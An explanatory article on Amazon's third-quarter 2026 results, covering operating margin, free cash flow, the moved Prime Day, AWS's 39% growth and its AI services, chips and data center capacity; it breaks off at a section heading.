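# Amazon's third-quarter 2026 results: record operating margin, 39% cloud growth and negative free cash flow

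## What Amazon reported, and the terms needed to read it

Amazon.com, Inc. is a Seattle company that sells goods online and rents out computing power. Jeff Bezos founded it in 1994 and is still its executive chair. Andy Jassy, who had run the computing business, became chief executive in July 2021. The company had about 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it must file with US regulators.

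On October 29, 2026, Amazon (2026) published its results for the third quarter (July to September). Operating margin, the share of sales left after the costs of running the business, reached 13.9%, the highest in its history. Sales at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business, grew 39.3%, their fastest pace in nearly five years. But over the twelve months through September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than it generated in cash from operations.

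### The three segments

Amazon divides its business into three segments and reports sales and profit for each. Two are retail businesses. North America covers what Amazon earns through its online and physical stores for that region: goods it sells itself, fees from independent sellers, advertising, and subscriptions such as Prime, the membership that includes fast free shipping. International covers the same kinds of revenue from online stores aimed at other countries. Amazon assigns sales to a segment by store, regardless of where the customer lives, so an American who orders from Amazon's German site adds to International sales.

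How much a purchase adds to Amazon's sales depends on who owned the goods. If Amazon bought a lamp from a manufacturer and resells it for $50, it records $50 in sales. If an independent seller sells the same lamp on Amazon's site, Amazon records only its commission and any fees for storing and shipping the lamp. These seller fees came to $172.2 billion in 2025, compared with $269.3 billion from Amazon's own online sales, according to *Segment Information* in its annual accounts. Advertising brought in another $68.6 billion.

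AWS, the third segment, is global. It rents computing, storage, databases and AI services to start-ups, large companies, government agencies and universities. Amazon's stores use some of the same infrastructure. Amazon splits the cost between the segments according to use, but they do not bill one another, so all of AWS's reported sales come from outside customers.

Amazon's 2025 sales were $716.9 billion, with $426.3 billion from North America, $161.9 billion from International and $128.7 billion from AWS. AWS brought in only 18% of the sales but earned 57% of the operating income. International earned 6% of the operating income, and had made a loss as recently as 2023.

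### Profit, cash and one machine

Profit and cash appear in separate financial statements. The income statement shows profit. The *Beginners' Guide to Financial Statement* (2007), published by the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares it to a flight of stairs, with sales at the top and another kind of cost subtracted at each step down. The cash flow statement records the money that came in and went out.

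An invented print shop shows how far apart the two can be. The shop sells $100,000 of posters a year and pays $70,000 for paper, wages and rent. At the start of its first year it also buys a printing press for $60,000 in cash, which the owner expects to last six years. For simplicity, the shop owes no tax or interest, and everyone pays immediately.

The $60,000 is **capital expenditure**, cash spent on something the business will use for years. Because the press will print posters for six years, accountants spread its cost over that time, and the yearly charge of $10,000 is **depreciation**. **Operating income** is sales minus the costs of running the business, including depreciation, before interest, investment gains and tax. For the shop, that is $100,000 minus $70,000 minus $10,000, or $20,000. **Operating margin** is operating income divided by sales, which is 20% for the shop.

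The shop took in $100,000 in cash and paid out $70,000 to run the business, so its **operating cash flow** was $30,000. Depreciation isn't subtracted because it isn't a cash payment; the shop paid for the press when it bought it. **Free cash flow** is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure, which here is $30,000 minus $60,000, or -$30,000. The shop therefore made a $20,000 profit in a year when its bank balance fell by $30,000.

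| The print shop | Year 1 | Year 2 | All six years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Running costs paid in cash | $70,000 | $70,000 | $420,000 |
| Depreciation | $10,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Operating income | $20,000 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Operating cash flow | $30,000 | $30,000 | $180,000 |
| Capital expenditure | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Free cash flow | −$30,000 | $30,000 | $120,000 |

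Over the six years, profit and free cash flow both total $120,000, and only the timing differs. That depends on the owner correctly estimating how long the press will last. The SEC's *What is an income statement?* defines depreciation by an asset's "estimated useful life". If the press gives out after three years, the shop has charged only half its cost by then, and the profits it reported were too high.

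Amazon's accounts follow the same steps with more items in between, as its release for the previous year's third quarter shows (Amazon, 2025). In the twelve months to September 30, 2025, net income was $76.5 billion. Amazon added back $61.9 billion of depreciation and similar charges that took no cash in the period, and $20.1 billion of employee pay in shares. After some smaller adjustments, operating cash flow was $130.7 billion. Amazon spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment, after subtracting incentives and proceeds from selling such assets, which left free cash flow of $14.8 billion.

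Standard US accounting rules don't define free cash flow, so it is worth checking what a company includes in it. Amazon's version excludes borrowing and money spent on buying shares, bonds or other companies, so it can differ from the change in the company's cash balance. In the twelve months to September 2025, free cash flow was positive but Amazon's cash fell by $8.2 billion, largely because it bought more securities than it sold. Similarly, free cash flow can be negative without reducing the company's cash if the company borrows or sells investments to cover the gap.

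### The quarter in figures

The table compares the third quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2025. Net sales is Amazon's term for revenue after returns and discounts. Dollar amounts are in billions, except earnings per share.

| Measure | Period covered | To Sept. 30, 2026 | To Sept. 30, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Net sales** | 3 months | $201.9 | $180.2 | +12% |
| North America | 3 months | $112.9 | $106.3 | +6% |
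| International | 3 months | $43.1 | $40.9 | +5% |
| AWS | 3 months | $46.0 | $33.0 | +39% |
| **Operating income** | 3 months | $28.1 | $17.4 | +61% |
| North America | 3 months | $8.7 | $4.8 | about +82% |
| International | 3 months | $1.6 | $1.2 | about +33% |
| AWS | 3 months | $17.8 | $11.4 | +55% |
| **Operating margin** | 3 months | 13.9% | 9.7% | +4.2 points |
| **Net income** | 3 months | $20.7 | $21.2 | −2% |
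| **Diluted earnings per share** | 3 months | $1.89 | $1.95 | −3% |
| **Operating cash flow** | 12 months | $168.3 | $130.7 | +29% |
| **Free cash flow** | 12 months | −$42.4 | $14.8 | −$57.2 |

The 2026 segment sales add up to $202.0 billion because of rounding. Two of the comparisons with the 2025 quarter are less direct than they look. Prime Day, Amazon's big annual sale, fell mostly in the second quarter in 2026 but entirely in the third quarter in 2025. Two large special charges, which are costs that Amazon singles out as unusual, also reduced operating income in the 2025 quarter.

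Operating income of $28.1 billion divided by sales of $201.9 billion gives an operating margin of 13.9%. The margin rose by 4.2 percentage points, or 420 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point).

Net income, by contrast, fell 2.4%. Net income is what remains after interest, investment gains and losses, and tax, and those items were unusually favorable in the 2025 quarter. Amazon had $17.4 billion of operating income in that quarter and $10.7 billion of non-operating income, of which $9.5 billion came from gains on its investments in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. After subtracting about $7 billion, nearly all of it tax, Amazon reported net income of $21.2 billion, which was more than its operating income. Without a gain of that size in the 2025 quarter, net income would have risen this year. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net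 income declines* (2026) reports the fall accurately, but the fall is a poor guide to how the stores and AWS performed.

Earnings per share is net income divided by the number of shares. The "diluted" version also counts the shares that would exist if holders converted other securities, such as employee stock awards, into ordinary stock. Diluted earnings per share fell slightly more than net income because the number of shares grew.

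### Three months and twelve months

Most rows of the table cover one quarter, but the two cash flow rows cover the trailing twelve months, which are the four most recent quarters added together. The negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion therefore covers October 1, 2025 to September 30, 2026. It is not directly comparable with the $28.1 billion of operating income, which covers only July through September 2026.

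The print shop has the same problem in its first December. In the last three months of the year it earned $5,000 of operating income, at its usual 20% margin, and took in $7,500 more cash than it spent. Its free cash flow for the twelve months is still minus $30,000, because that period includes the purchase of the press. In Amazon's 2025 accounts, free cash flow for the third quarter alone works out at about $1.3 billion, while the twelve-month figure in that quarter's release was $14.8 billion.

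The longer period is useful for cash flow because Amazon's business is seasonal. Amazon sells most in the last quarter of the year and tries to collect from shoppers before it has to pay suppliers, so cash tends to build up around the holidays. Operating cash flow was $45.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024, nearly as much as the $49.5 billion in the whole first half of 2025. A twelve-month total always includes each season once, but it is slow to reflect recent changes because each new report replaces only one of the four quarters.

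The record margin, by contrast, covers a single quarter, which can be better or worse than the year around it. A year earlier, the quarterly margin was 9.7% and the margin over the trailing twelve months was 11.0%, a difference that came largely from the special charges.

Amazon also gives AWS's sales as a "run rate" of $184 billion, which is the quarter's $46.0 billion multiplied by four. For a growing business, the run rate is higher than the sales of any twelve months so far. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, AWS's run rate would have been $132 billion, while its sales over the preceding year were $121.9 billion.

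### A record margin beside a cash outflow

Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash over the twelve months, 29% more than in the year before. Free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion, which implies that Amazon spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives, up from $115.9 billion a year earlier. Amazon attributes the increase mainly to investment in artificial intelligence.

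*Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), an Associated Press report, covered both the strong cloud growth and investors' worry about free cash flow. The shares fell 7% that evening. Amazon's annual report describes the company's financial focus as "long-term, sustainable growth in free cash flow" and warns that spending on technology can reduce that cash flow in the short term.

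The print shop shows that a company can report its best operating margin ever and an outflow of this size in the same results. But the shop's first-year profit of $20,000 and cash outflow of $30,000 would be the same whether its press stayed busy for six years or its customers left and the press stood idle from the start of the second year. For Amazon, the questions are what raised the margin while spending on equipment was climbing so fast, and whether the margin can hold and cash flow can recover once more of that equipment's cost reaches the income statement.

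## Sales growth and the moved Prime Day

Amazon's sales grew 12% in the third quarter, but two things other than demand held growth down. Foreign currencies were worth fewer dollars than a year earlier, and Amazon says sales would have grown 13% without that change. Amazon also held most of Prime Day before the quarter began. It says growth would otherwise have been about four percentage points higher, or roughly 16%.

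AWS accounted for $13.0 billion of the $21.8 billion increase in sales. The two retail segments, which together sell more than three times as much as AWS, added only $8.8 billion. Prime Day is a retail event, so its move matters most for these two segments.

### What exchange rates did

Amazon reports in dollars, but many of its customers pay in euros, pounds or yen. If a shopper on its German site spends €100 in each of two years while the euro falls from $1.20 to $1.15, Amazon's reported sales to that shopper fall from $120 to $115. To remove this effect, accountants convert this year's foreign sales at last year's exchange rates before calculating growth.

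Exchange rates reduced third-quarter sales by $0.9 billion. This lowered growth by only half a percentage point, from 12.6% to 12.1%, although the rounded figures are 13% and 12%. The effect was largest in the International segment, which grew 5% in dollars and 8% without currency changes.

Exchange rates had increased sales in earlier quarters rather than reducing them. They added $1.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, raising growth from 12% to 13%, according to Amazon (2025). In the first quarter of 2026 they added $2.9 billion, and Amazon (2026) reported growth of 17%, or 15% without the currency effect. Reported growth fell by about five percentage points between the first and third quarters of 2026, and exchange rates account for roughly half of that decline.

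### Where and why the sale moved

Amazon held Prime Day in July in 2025, but in 2026 the event ran from June 23 to June 26, which moved it from the third quarter to the second. 9to5Mac (2026) lists 22 countries that took part on those dates, including the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany and France. Amazon planned to keep the event in the third quarter in some other big markets, including Australia, Brazil, India and Japan, according to Retail TouchPoints' *What's Behind Amazon's Prime Day Calendar Change?* (2026).

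Amazon said it moved Prime Day because of a crowded summer. In Reuters' *Amazon moves Prime Day back to June, keeps it a four-day event* (2026), Jamil Ghani, the Amazon vice president who runs Prime internationally, cited the men's soccer World Cup and the 250th anniversary of US independence on July 4. The new dates still overlapped with the World Cup, which ran from June 11 to July 19, but they avoided its last weeks and the July 4 holiday. According to Chain Store Age, Amazon had moved the event out of July only twice before, to October in 2020 and to June in 2021.

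The earlier date doesn't seem to have put American shoppers off. Online spending in the United States during the event reached $26.4 billion, 9.3% more than in 2025, according to Adobe data reported in *Amazon's Prime Day drives online sales in the US up 9.3%* (James, 2026). But that total covers all online retailers, many of which run their own sales at the same time, so it doesn't show how much Amazon sold.

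### Two ways to remove the shift

Amazon doesn't give Prime Day's sales in its results, but its four-point adjustment implies roughly $7 billion, which is 4% of the $180.2 billion of sales in the third quarter of 2025. Another $7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would have brought sales to about $209 billion and growth to 16%.

The true amount could be a little smaller, depending on how Amazon made the adjustment. In its July forecast, Amazon (2026) said the calculation excluded Prime Day from both years. Removing about $6 billion from the 2025 quarter and nothing from the 2026 quarter is enough to raise growth to 16%, because 2026 sales are then compared with a smaller 2025 figure.

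That July forecast also gives some reason to trust the adjustment, because Amazon predicted the shift would reduce third-quarter growth by "nearly 400 basis points" three months before it had any disappointing sales to explain. But the estimate is Amazon's own, and outsiders can't check the Prime Day figures behind it.

One way to check the result, without estimating what Prime Day was worth, is to add the second and third quarters together. Each pair of quarters contains one Prime Day for every country, whether or not the sale moved. Combined sales grew 15.7%, from $347.9 billion in 2025 ($167.7 billion plus $180.2 billion) to $402.5 billion in 2026 ($200.6 billion plus $201.9 billion). That is very close to Amazon's adjusted figure.

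The sum averages two quarters, so it could hide a slowdown from one to the next. Amazon reported growth of 20% in the second quarter, and EMARKETER's *Amazon builds a stronger retail ecosystem with AI, ads, and grocery* (2026) noted at the time that Prime Day had boosted the comparison. Without the estimated $7 billion from the Prime Day shift, growth in that quarter would have been about 15%. The reported rates for the first three quarters of 2026 were 17%, 20% and 12%. Excluding currency changes and the Prime Day shift, they were much steadier, at roughly 15%, 15% and 16% to 17%.

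### How the stores did

The same addition works for each part of the business. The last column below shows the earlier pace of growth, using the first quarter of 2026, since Prime Day did not fall in the first quarter of 2025 or 2026. The retail segments include online store and advertising sales, so the rows overlap.

| | Q2 + Q3 2025, $ billion | Q2 + Q3 2026, $ billion | Growth, Q2 + Q3 | Growth, Q3 alone | Growth, Q1 2026, without currency changes |
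|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All sales | 347.9 | 402.5 | 16% | 12% | 15% |
| North America | 206.3 | 229.1 | 11% | 6% | 12% |
| International | 77.7 | 85.3 | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| AWS | 63.9 | 88.2 | 38% | 39% | 28% |
| Online stores | 128.9 | about 139 | about 8% | 2% | 9% |
| Advertising | 33.4 | 39.4 | 18% | 11% | 22% |

Amazon's online stores sales, which are sales of its own goods, grew 2% in the third quarter, the slowest pace since early 2023, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese-language report on Amazon's call with analysts. Growth was about 8% over the second and third quarters combined. In each of the four quarters before those, sales had grown between 8% and 10%, excluding currency changes, so the slowdown mostly disappears when the periods compared both include Prime Day.

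North America's sales grew 11% over the two quarters, compared with 12% in the first quarter and 10% or 11% in the last three quarters of 2025. International sales grew 10%, or about 11% without currency changes, the same as in the first quarter. After the adjustment, sales growth in the stores has slowed by about one point at most and shows no sign of speeding up. The rise in Amazon's total growth rate since the first quarter came from AWS.

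In Amazon's release, North America's sales rose 6%, from $106.3 billion to $112.9 billion, and International's rose 8% excluding changes in exchange rates. Neither figure is adjusted for the moved Prime Day. 鲍's report presents both as the growth that remains after removing the Prime Day effect, which would mean that North America's growth had halved since the first quarter. Adjusting for the move by adding $7 billion back to the two retail segments raises their combined growth from 6% to about 11%.

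### Groceries and faster delivery

Amazon attributes much of its retail growth to groceries and quicker delivery. People buy groceries far more often than goods such as lamps, but few will wait two days for milk. During the first quarter of 2026, Amazon extended same-day delivery of perishable food to more than 2,300 communities, according to Chain Store Age. Jassy, the chief executive, said that sales of perishables had grown more than 40-fold in a year, a multiple so large that the starting amount must have been small.

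Delivery of other goods also sped up. Amazon reported in July that it had delivered over 40% more items to Prime members the same day or overnight in the first half of the year. By then it had also expanded Amazon Now, which delivers everyday goods in 30 minutes or less, to more than 250 cities and towns in nine countries. Monthly users of fresh groceries rose 50% in half a year, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript and summary of the July call with analysts. 鲍 reported that by the October call, groceries and everyday essentials were growing three times as fast as Amazon's other retail categories.

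Management's evidence that groceries increase Amazon's other sales is weaker. Customers who get fresh food delivered the same day buy seven times as many everyday essentials as those who don't, and spend more than twice as much on things like clothing and furnishings. But the people who try a new grocery service are probably those who already bought a lot from Amazon. A better test would measure how customers' spending changed after the service reached their town, and compare that with the change over the same period in similar towns that didn't have it yet.

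Amazon's sales tables have no line for groceries, so their contribution to growth is hard to measure. Amazon counts food ordered online under online stores and food that shoppers pick off the shelf under physical stores, where sales grew only 4% in each of the first two quarters of 2026. The number of items sold provides indirect evidence. In the first quarter, units sold by Amazon and its independent sellers rose 15%, while, excluding currency changes, revenue from online stores rose 9% and seller fees rose 12%. Revenue per item must have fallen, which could mean that customers were adding more low-priced items such as toothpaste and bananas to their orders, though lower prices would have the same effect.

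### Advertising slowed more than the stores

Brands and independent sellers pay Amazon to show their products in its search results, on other websites and during Prime Video programs. They have more reason to advertise when a sale draws shoppers, so moving Prime Day also took advertising revenue out of the third quarter.

Advertising revenue rose from $17.703 billion to $19.637 billion, according to the quarterly Amazon figures in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves to June* (Rijo, 2026). That is an increase of 10.9% in dollars, or 12% excluding currency changes. Xinhua reports the first rate, rounded to 11%, and *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) reports the second.

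Either rate is a sharp drop from 26% in the second quarter and 22% in each of the four quarters before it. Amazon blamed "timing anomalies primarily related to Prime Day (and a couple other timing factors)". On the call, management said such temporary factors had taken about 8.5 points off growth. Adding them back to the 12% gives 20.5%, slightly below the earlier 22%.

Advertising revenue for the second and third quarters combined grew 18%, or nearly 19% excluding currency changes, which is three or four points below the earlier 22%.

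The 8.5 points are hard to explain by Prime Day alone, even though the gap between 20.5% and 19% may look small. They amount to about $1.5 billion of advertising. If all of that had moved into the second quarter, the rest of that quarter's advertising would have grown only about 17%, well below 22%. Live sports also helped advertising in the spring; PPC Land (2026) reported that Amazon had sold out its advertising slots in four live sports properties. So either advertising was already slowing by then, or much of the 8.5 points came from the other timing factors.

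Amazon also expects advertising growth to slow to "in the high teens" in the fourth quarter, from 22% a year earlier. That would bring in about $25 billion. Prime Day's move can't explain the slowdown, because the fourth quarter has no Prime Day in either year. Herrera wrote that Amazon's businesses outside the cloud were weakening. Most of the apparent weakness in the stores comes from Prime Day's move, but advertising seems to have lost a few points of growth.

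## How AWS reached 39% growth

AWS's growth rate nearly doubled in a year, from 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 39.3% in the third quarter of 2026. It has risen for six quarters in a row, 鲍 reported. In July, when growth had reached 36.7%, Jassy said AWS was less than half its current size when it last grew so quickly, according to StatementDog.

The table shows this growth alongside sequential growth, which is the change from the quarter just before.

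| Quarter | AWS sales, $ billion | Growth from a year earlier | Increase from the previous quarter, $ billion | Sequential growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q3 2025 | 33.0 | 20.2% | 2.1 | 7% |
| Q4 2025 | 35.6 | 24% | 2.6 | 8% |
| Q1 2026 | 37.6 | 28% | 2.0 | 6% |
| Q2 2026 | 42.2 | 36.7% | 4.6 | 12% |
| Q3 2026 | 46.0 | 39.3% | 3.8 | 9% |

### Faster over a year, slower over a quarter

AWS's yearly growth rose from 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 39% in the third, even though its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from 12% to 9%. Yearly growth combines the last four quarterly increases, so each new quarter's increase replaces the one from a year earlier. The 9% increase in the third quarter of 2026 replaced a 7% increase in the third quarter of 2025, when AWS's sales rose by only $2.1 billion, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). The other three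 increases stayed the same, which gives yearly growth of about 39% (1.367 × 1.09 ÷ 1.07 = 1.39).

The second quarter's $4.6 billion increase was unusually large, about 80% larger than the previous record, the $2.6 billion that StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* gives for the last quarter of 2025. The third quarter's $3.8 billion increase was AWS's second largest. The calendar explains some of the unevenness, because AWS charges for much of its computing by the hour or second and the first quarter is two days shorter than the fourth. Sales per day rose 8% in the first quarter of 2026, 11% in the second and 8% in the third.

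Growth of 9% a quarter compounds to 41% a year (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), close to the rate of over 40% that Jassy projects for both 2027 and 2028. The second quarter's 12% growth, if sustained for a year, would have compounded to 57%.

If AWS keeps growing at 9% a quarter, its yearly growth will be about 41% in the fourth quarter of 2026 and 45% in the first quarter of 2027, before returning to 41% in the second. The temporary rise would come from a 9% quarter replacing the weak 6% quarter of early 2026 in the yearly figure. Amazon could therefore report faster yearly growth for two more quarters even if quarterly growth stayed the same.

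### What a run rate of $184 billion assumes

The run rate of $184 billion, four times the third quarter's sales, is what AWS would sell in a year if sales stayed at that level. Its sales over the twelve months to September were $161.4 billion, the sum of the last four rows of the table. If sales kept growing 9% a quarter, they would total about $229 billion over the next twelve months.

Jassy said in July that AWS would rank 24th on the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, if it were a separate company. That ranking used AWS's run rate at the time, $169 billion. The list uses a full year's sales, and AWS had sold $148.4 billion over the previous twelve months. The comparison favors AWS because a fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its sales over the past year.

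### AI and the rest of AWS

Amazon divides AWS's services into AI and everything else, which it calls "core". The AI services had a run rate of over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a piece by Jassy on AWS and AI (Amazon, 2026). Amazon reported a run rate of over $25 billion in its second-quarter results (Amazon, 2026).

Dividing by four gives AI sales of about $3.8 billion in the first quarter and $6.3 billion in the second. The $2.5 billion increase is a little more than half of the $4.6 billion AWS added between those quarters. The estimate is rough because "over $25 billion" could mean $26 billion or $29 billion.

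The core services were growing quickly too. Amazon said that its AI revenue had at least doubled in a year, so if AI sales were $6.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, they were at most $3.1 billion a year earlier. Subtracting AI sales from AWS's total in both years shows that core sales grew by between 16%, if AWS sold no AI services in 2025, and about 29%, if AI revenue exactly doubled. Core services therefore accounted for between 45% and 72% of AWS's growth in that quarter. The share would be lower if AI revenue was well above $25 billion.

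Jassy has also compared the $15 billion with AWS's run rate three years after its launch, which was $58 million. AI revenue was nearly 260 times larger at what he considers the same stage. But AWS's AI services started with existing customers and data centers, which AWS itself did not have at launch.

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, made up "well over" half of the AI revenue in the third quarter, according to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). Training a model takes a great deal of computing for a limited time, and the developer may not train another afterward. Inference continues for as long as people use the model, and it grows with the number of requests.

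Much of this demand comes from a few AI developers. Jassy described it in July as a barbell, with AI labs at one end "consuming gobs and gobs of compute". At the other end, companies use AI for jobs such as customer service and fraud detection. The middle consists of the programs businesses already run every day, most of which don't yet use AI much. Jassy expected these to become the largest source of demand, but wasn't sure they would grow as steeply as the labs have.

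### Bedrock and the OpenAI models

Bedrock is the AWS service that lets customers use AI models from several developers. A bank, for example, can use a model on Bedrock to summarize loan applications, paying for each use instead of renting and managing the chips itself. It can also switch to another developer's model while keeping the same security controls.

Amazon's growth figures for Bedrock are hard to convert into sales. Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes, as a year earlier. Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. Jassy called it the fastest-growing multibillion-dollar service in AWS's history, which suggests annual revenue of at least $2 billion. But Amazon gave no exact amount, and the sales added by sevenfold growth depend on the starting point. They would be $600 million if spending started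 at $100 million, and $6 billion if it started at $1 billion.

Most of Bedrock's revenue also appears to be very recent. Customers' spending on Bedrock rose 170% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In the second quarter, they spent more than in all previous quarters combined. By then Bedrock had hundreds of thousands of customers and had gained more in six months than in its first two years.

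OpenAI's models may have contributed to AWS's growth. Amazon announced with its first-quarter results that it was adding them to Bedrock, after Microsoft's exclusive right to offer them had ended. It has since added newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a preview of a service that uses OpenAI's technology to build AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps). The models became available shortly before AWS's record increase in the second quarter, but so did a lot of new data center capacity. Amazon hasn't published how much customers spend on OpenAI's models through Bedrock, so the size of any contribution is unknown.

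Jassy told analysts in October that Bedrock could become as big as EC2, AWS's main service for renting servers. The argument is that within two or three years, six to eight models will each be able to handle at least 95% of tasks, and most customers will use more than one. That would suit Bedrock, which offers models from many developers. If one model stayed far ahead, customers would have less reason to want a choice, and its developer could sell to them directly.

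### Amazon's own chips

The two main kinds of chip Amazon designs for AWS are Trainium, an accelerator for training and running AI models, and Graviton, a general-purpose processor (CPU) for ordinary software. AWS customers rent servers that contain these chips or use services that run on them. Trainium handles most of Bedrock's inference, according to Amazon's fourth-quarter results (2026).

Those results put the chip business's run rate at over $10 billion. It passed $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $25 billion in the second. According to MarketBeat, the first-quarter figure would have been about $50 billion had the business been a separate company. A company that sells chips can record the whole price at the time of sale, whereas AWS collects rent over several years.

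The $25 billion for chips and the $25 billion for AI overlap, so they can't be added together. When a customer pays to run a model on Trainium, the payment counts as both AI revenue and chip revenue. Revenue from Graviton, another Amazon chip, belongs mostly to core services.

Not all of the chip revenue is new to AWS, either. Amazon says Graviton offers up to 30% to 40% more performance for the money than comparable servers, and 98% of EC2's thousand largest customers use it. A customer who moves a website from an Intel-based server to a cheaper Graviton one increases Amazon's chip revenue but may reduce AWS's total revenue. Amazon says its chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter, as 鲍 reported. The chips still add to AWS's growth if customers use AWS more because of the lower prices, or if Trainium provides capacity that AWS couldn't have bought from Nvidia, the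 main maker of AI accelerators.

Customers' commitments to spend on Trainium and Graviton chips rose more than 20-fold in a year, and those for Trainium alone had passed $225 billion by the first-quarter call. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made multiyear commitments. AWS records this money as revenue only when it delivers the computing, so the commitments explain little of the 39% growth. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS by the end of 2027.

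### AI work that uses ordinary servers

Management's remaining explanation is that AI use can also increase demand for the core services. Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to rebook passengers after a canceled flight. An AI accelerator runs the model that decides what to do next. The agent looks up the booking in a database, searches for free seats, changes the ticket and saves a record of what it did. Those steps mostly use ordinary CPUs and storage, so one AI task can add to both AI and core revenue.

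Jassy says some training does the same. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it did. If the task is to repair a program, CPUs can run the repaired program to test it. Companies also store the documents their models search, often in vector databases, which represent text as lists of numbers so software can find passages with similar meanings.

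Use of agents is rising. Tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, the part of Bedrock for running agents, according to Millward. They deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. Lambda, which runs pieces of customers' code on demand, passed a run rate of $1 billion, but that is only about half a percent of AWS's run rate.

Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, said in July that customers who invest in AI also spend more on core services. This fits the explanation, but a fast-growing company would probably spend more on both anyway. Companies are also still moving ordinary programs from their own machines to the cloud, and Jassy estimates that 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to on-premises systems. Amazon could separate these effects by publishing how much core computing its AI customers use for agents and training.

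The table shows which of management's explanations come with amounts of money.

| Explanation | Dollar figure | Multiple or share |
|---|---|---|
| AI services as a whole | Run rate over $25 billion (Q2 2026) | Inference "well over" half (Q3 2026) |
| Bedrock | "Multibillion-dollar", with no exact amount | Tokens up nearly 17-fold; Fortune 500 spending up nearly sevenfold |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | None | None |
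| Trainium and Graviton | Run rate over $25 billion (Q2 2026) | Commitments up more than 20-fold |
| Core services used by AI | None | None |

### Selling capacity as it arrives

AWS can sell only as much computing capacity as it has. The day before the results, Bishop (2026) wrote in *Amazon earnings preview* that demand exceeded supply and that customers had booked AWS's capacity for 2026 and most of 2027. Jassy told analysts that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast.

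One accelerator every 14 seconds is about 2.25 million a year, or 570,000 a quarter. For comparison, Amazon had installed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total by February 2026. But the number of chips is a crude measure of capacity, because a large Nvidia chip can do far more work than a small or older one.

Amazon measures its data center capacity in electrical power, because the power supply limits how many chips a data center can run. It added 3.8 gigawatts in the twelve months to the third quarter of 2025 and planned to add at least one more gigawatt in the following quarter, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*. It planned to double its total capacity by the end of 2027, and Jassy said in July 2026 that it was still on schedule.

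Doubling capacity in two years means compound growth of about 41% a year, close to AWS's current sales growth of 39%. If Amazon carries out the plan and fills the new space, AWS could keep growing at about 40% without earning more from each unit of power. This comparison is only approximate, because a gigawatt used for AI accelerators may earn more or less than one used for storage and ordinary servers.

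Supply limits can also make growth uneven. Amazon starts spending on a data center about two years before installing any servers, and buys the servers a few months before using them. Revenue starts almost immediately once they are running. Sales can therefore jump in a quarter when several large sites open, even if demand has hardly changed.

That may be why sequential growth was 12% in the second quarter and 9% in the third. In July, Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether new capacity had driven the second-quarter acceleration. Jassy agreed that AWS was adding a lot of capacity, but also credited its range of services, its security and the data customers already keep there. These are reasons to choose AWS over a rival, but when AWS is short of capacity, extra demand can't increase its sales much until more servers arrive.

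Jassy said AWS wouldn't be able to meet all of its demand in 2026, even after spending $220 billion, and expected the same in 2027. This shortage is harder to verify because outsiders can't see the list of waiting customers. Buyers who fear a shortage may reserve more than they need, which makes demand look stronger than it is. The sales figures are better evidence that customers are paying for the capacity AWS has already installed.

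### How much of the growth is price

Sellers can often raise prices when a product is scarce. Amazon doesn't report how much of AWS's growth came from higher prices and how much from greater use, but its contracts limit how quickly a price increase could affect sales. Jassy told analysts in July that prices are fixed for the length of a signed contract. Most new AI capacity was going to customers on terms of at least five years. AWS can still charge more in new contracts, and some customers use its services on demand without one.

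Suppose, for illustration, that a third of AWS's third-quarter sales came from new agreements and on-demand use, at prices 10% higher than a year earlier. Higher prices would then account for about four of the 39 percentage points of growth, and greater use for the other 35.

If a contract for an older Trainium server ends while newer chips are sold out, AWS may also be able to rent the server out again at a higher price, which would increase sales without new equipment. Amazon's results don't show whether this has happened. Any gain so far is probably small, because AWS is adding accelerators so fast that older ones make up a shrinking share of the total.

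Some price changes reduce growth. Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock rose sevenfold, but Bedrock's token use grew much faster. If total customer spending had also risen sevenfold, average revenue per token would have fallen by more than half, which could reflect lower prices or a shift to cheaper models. Customers who move to Amazon's own chips also pay less for the same work.

Rising component costs may make price more important to AWS's growth in future. Memory, hard drives and other storage have become more expensive, and Jassy said that AWS considers its costs when it sets prices in new agreements. Customers would then pay more for the same amount of computing, and the extra sales would partly cover Amazon's higher costs.

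## AWS's order backlog, its largest AI customers and the growth forecast

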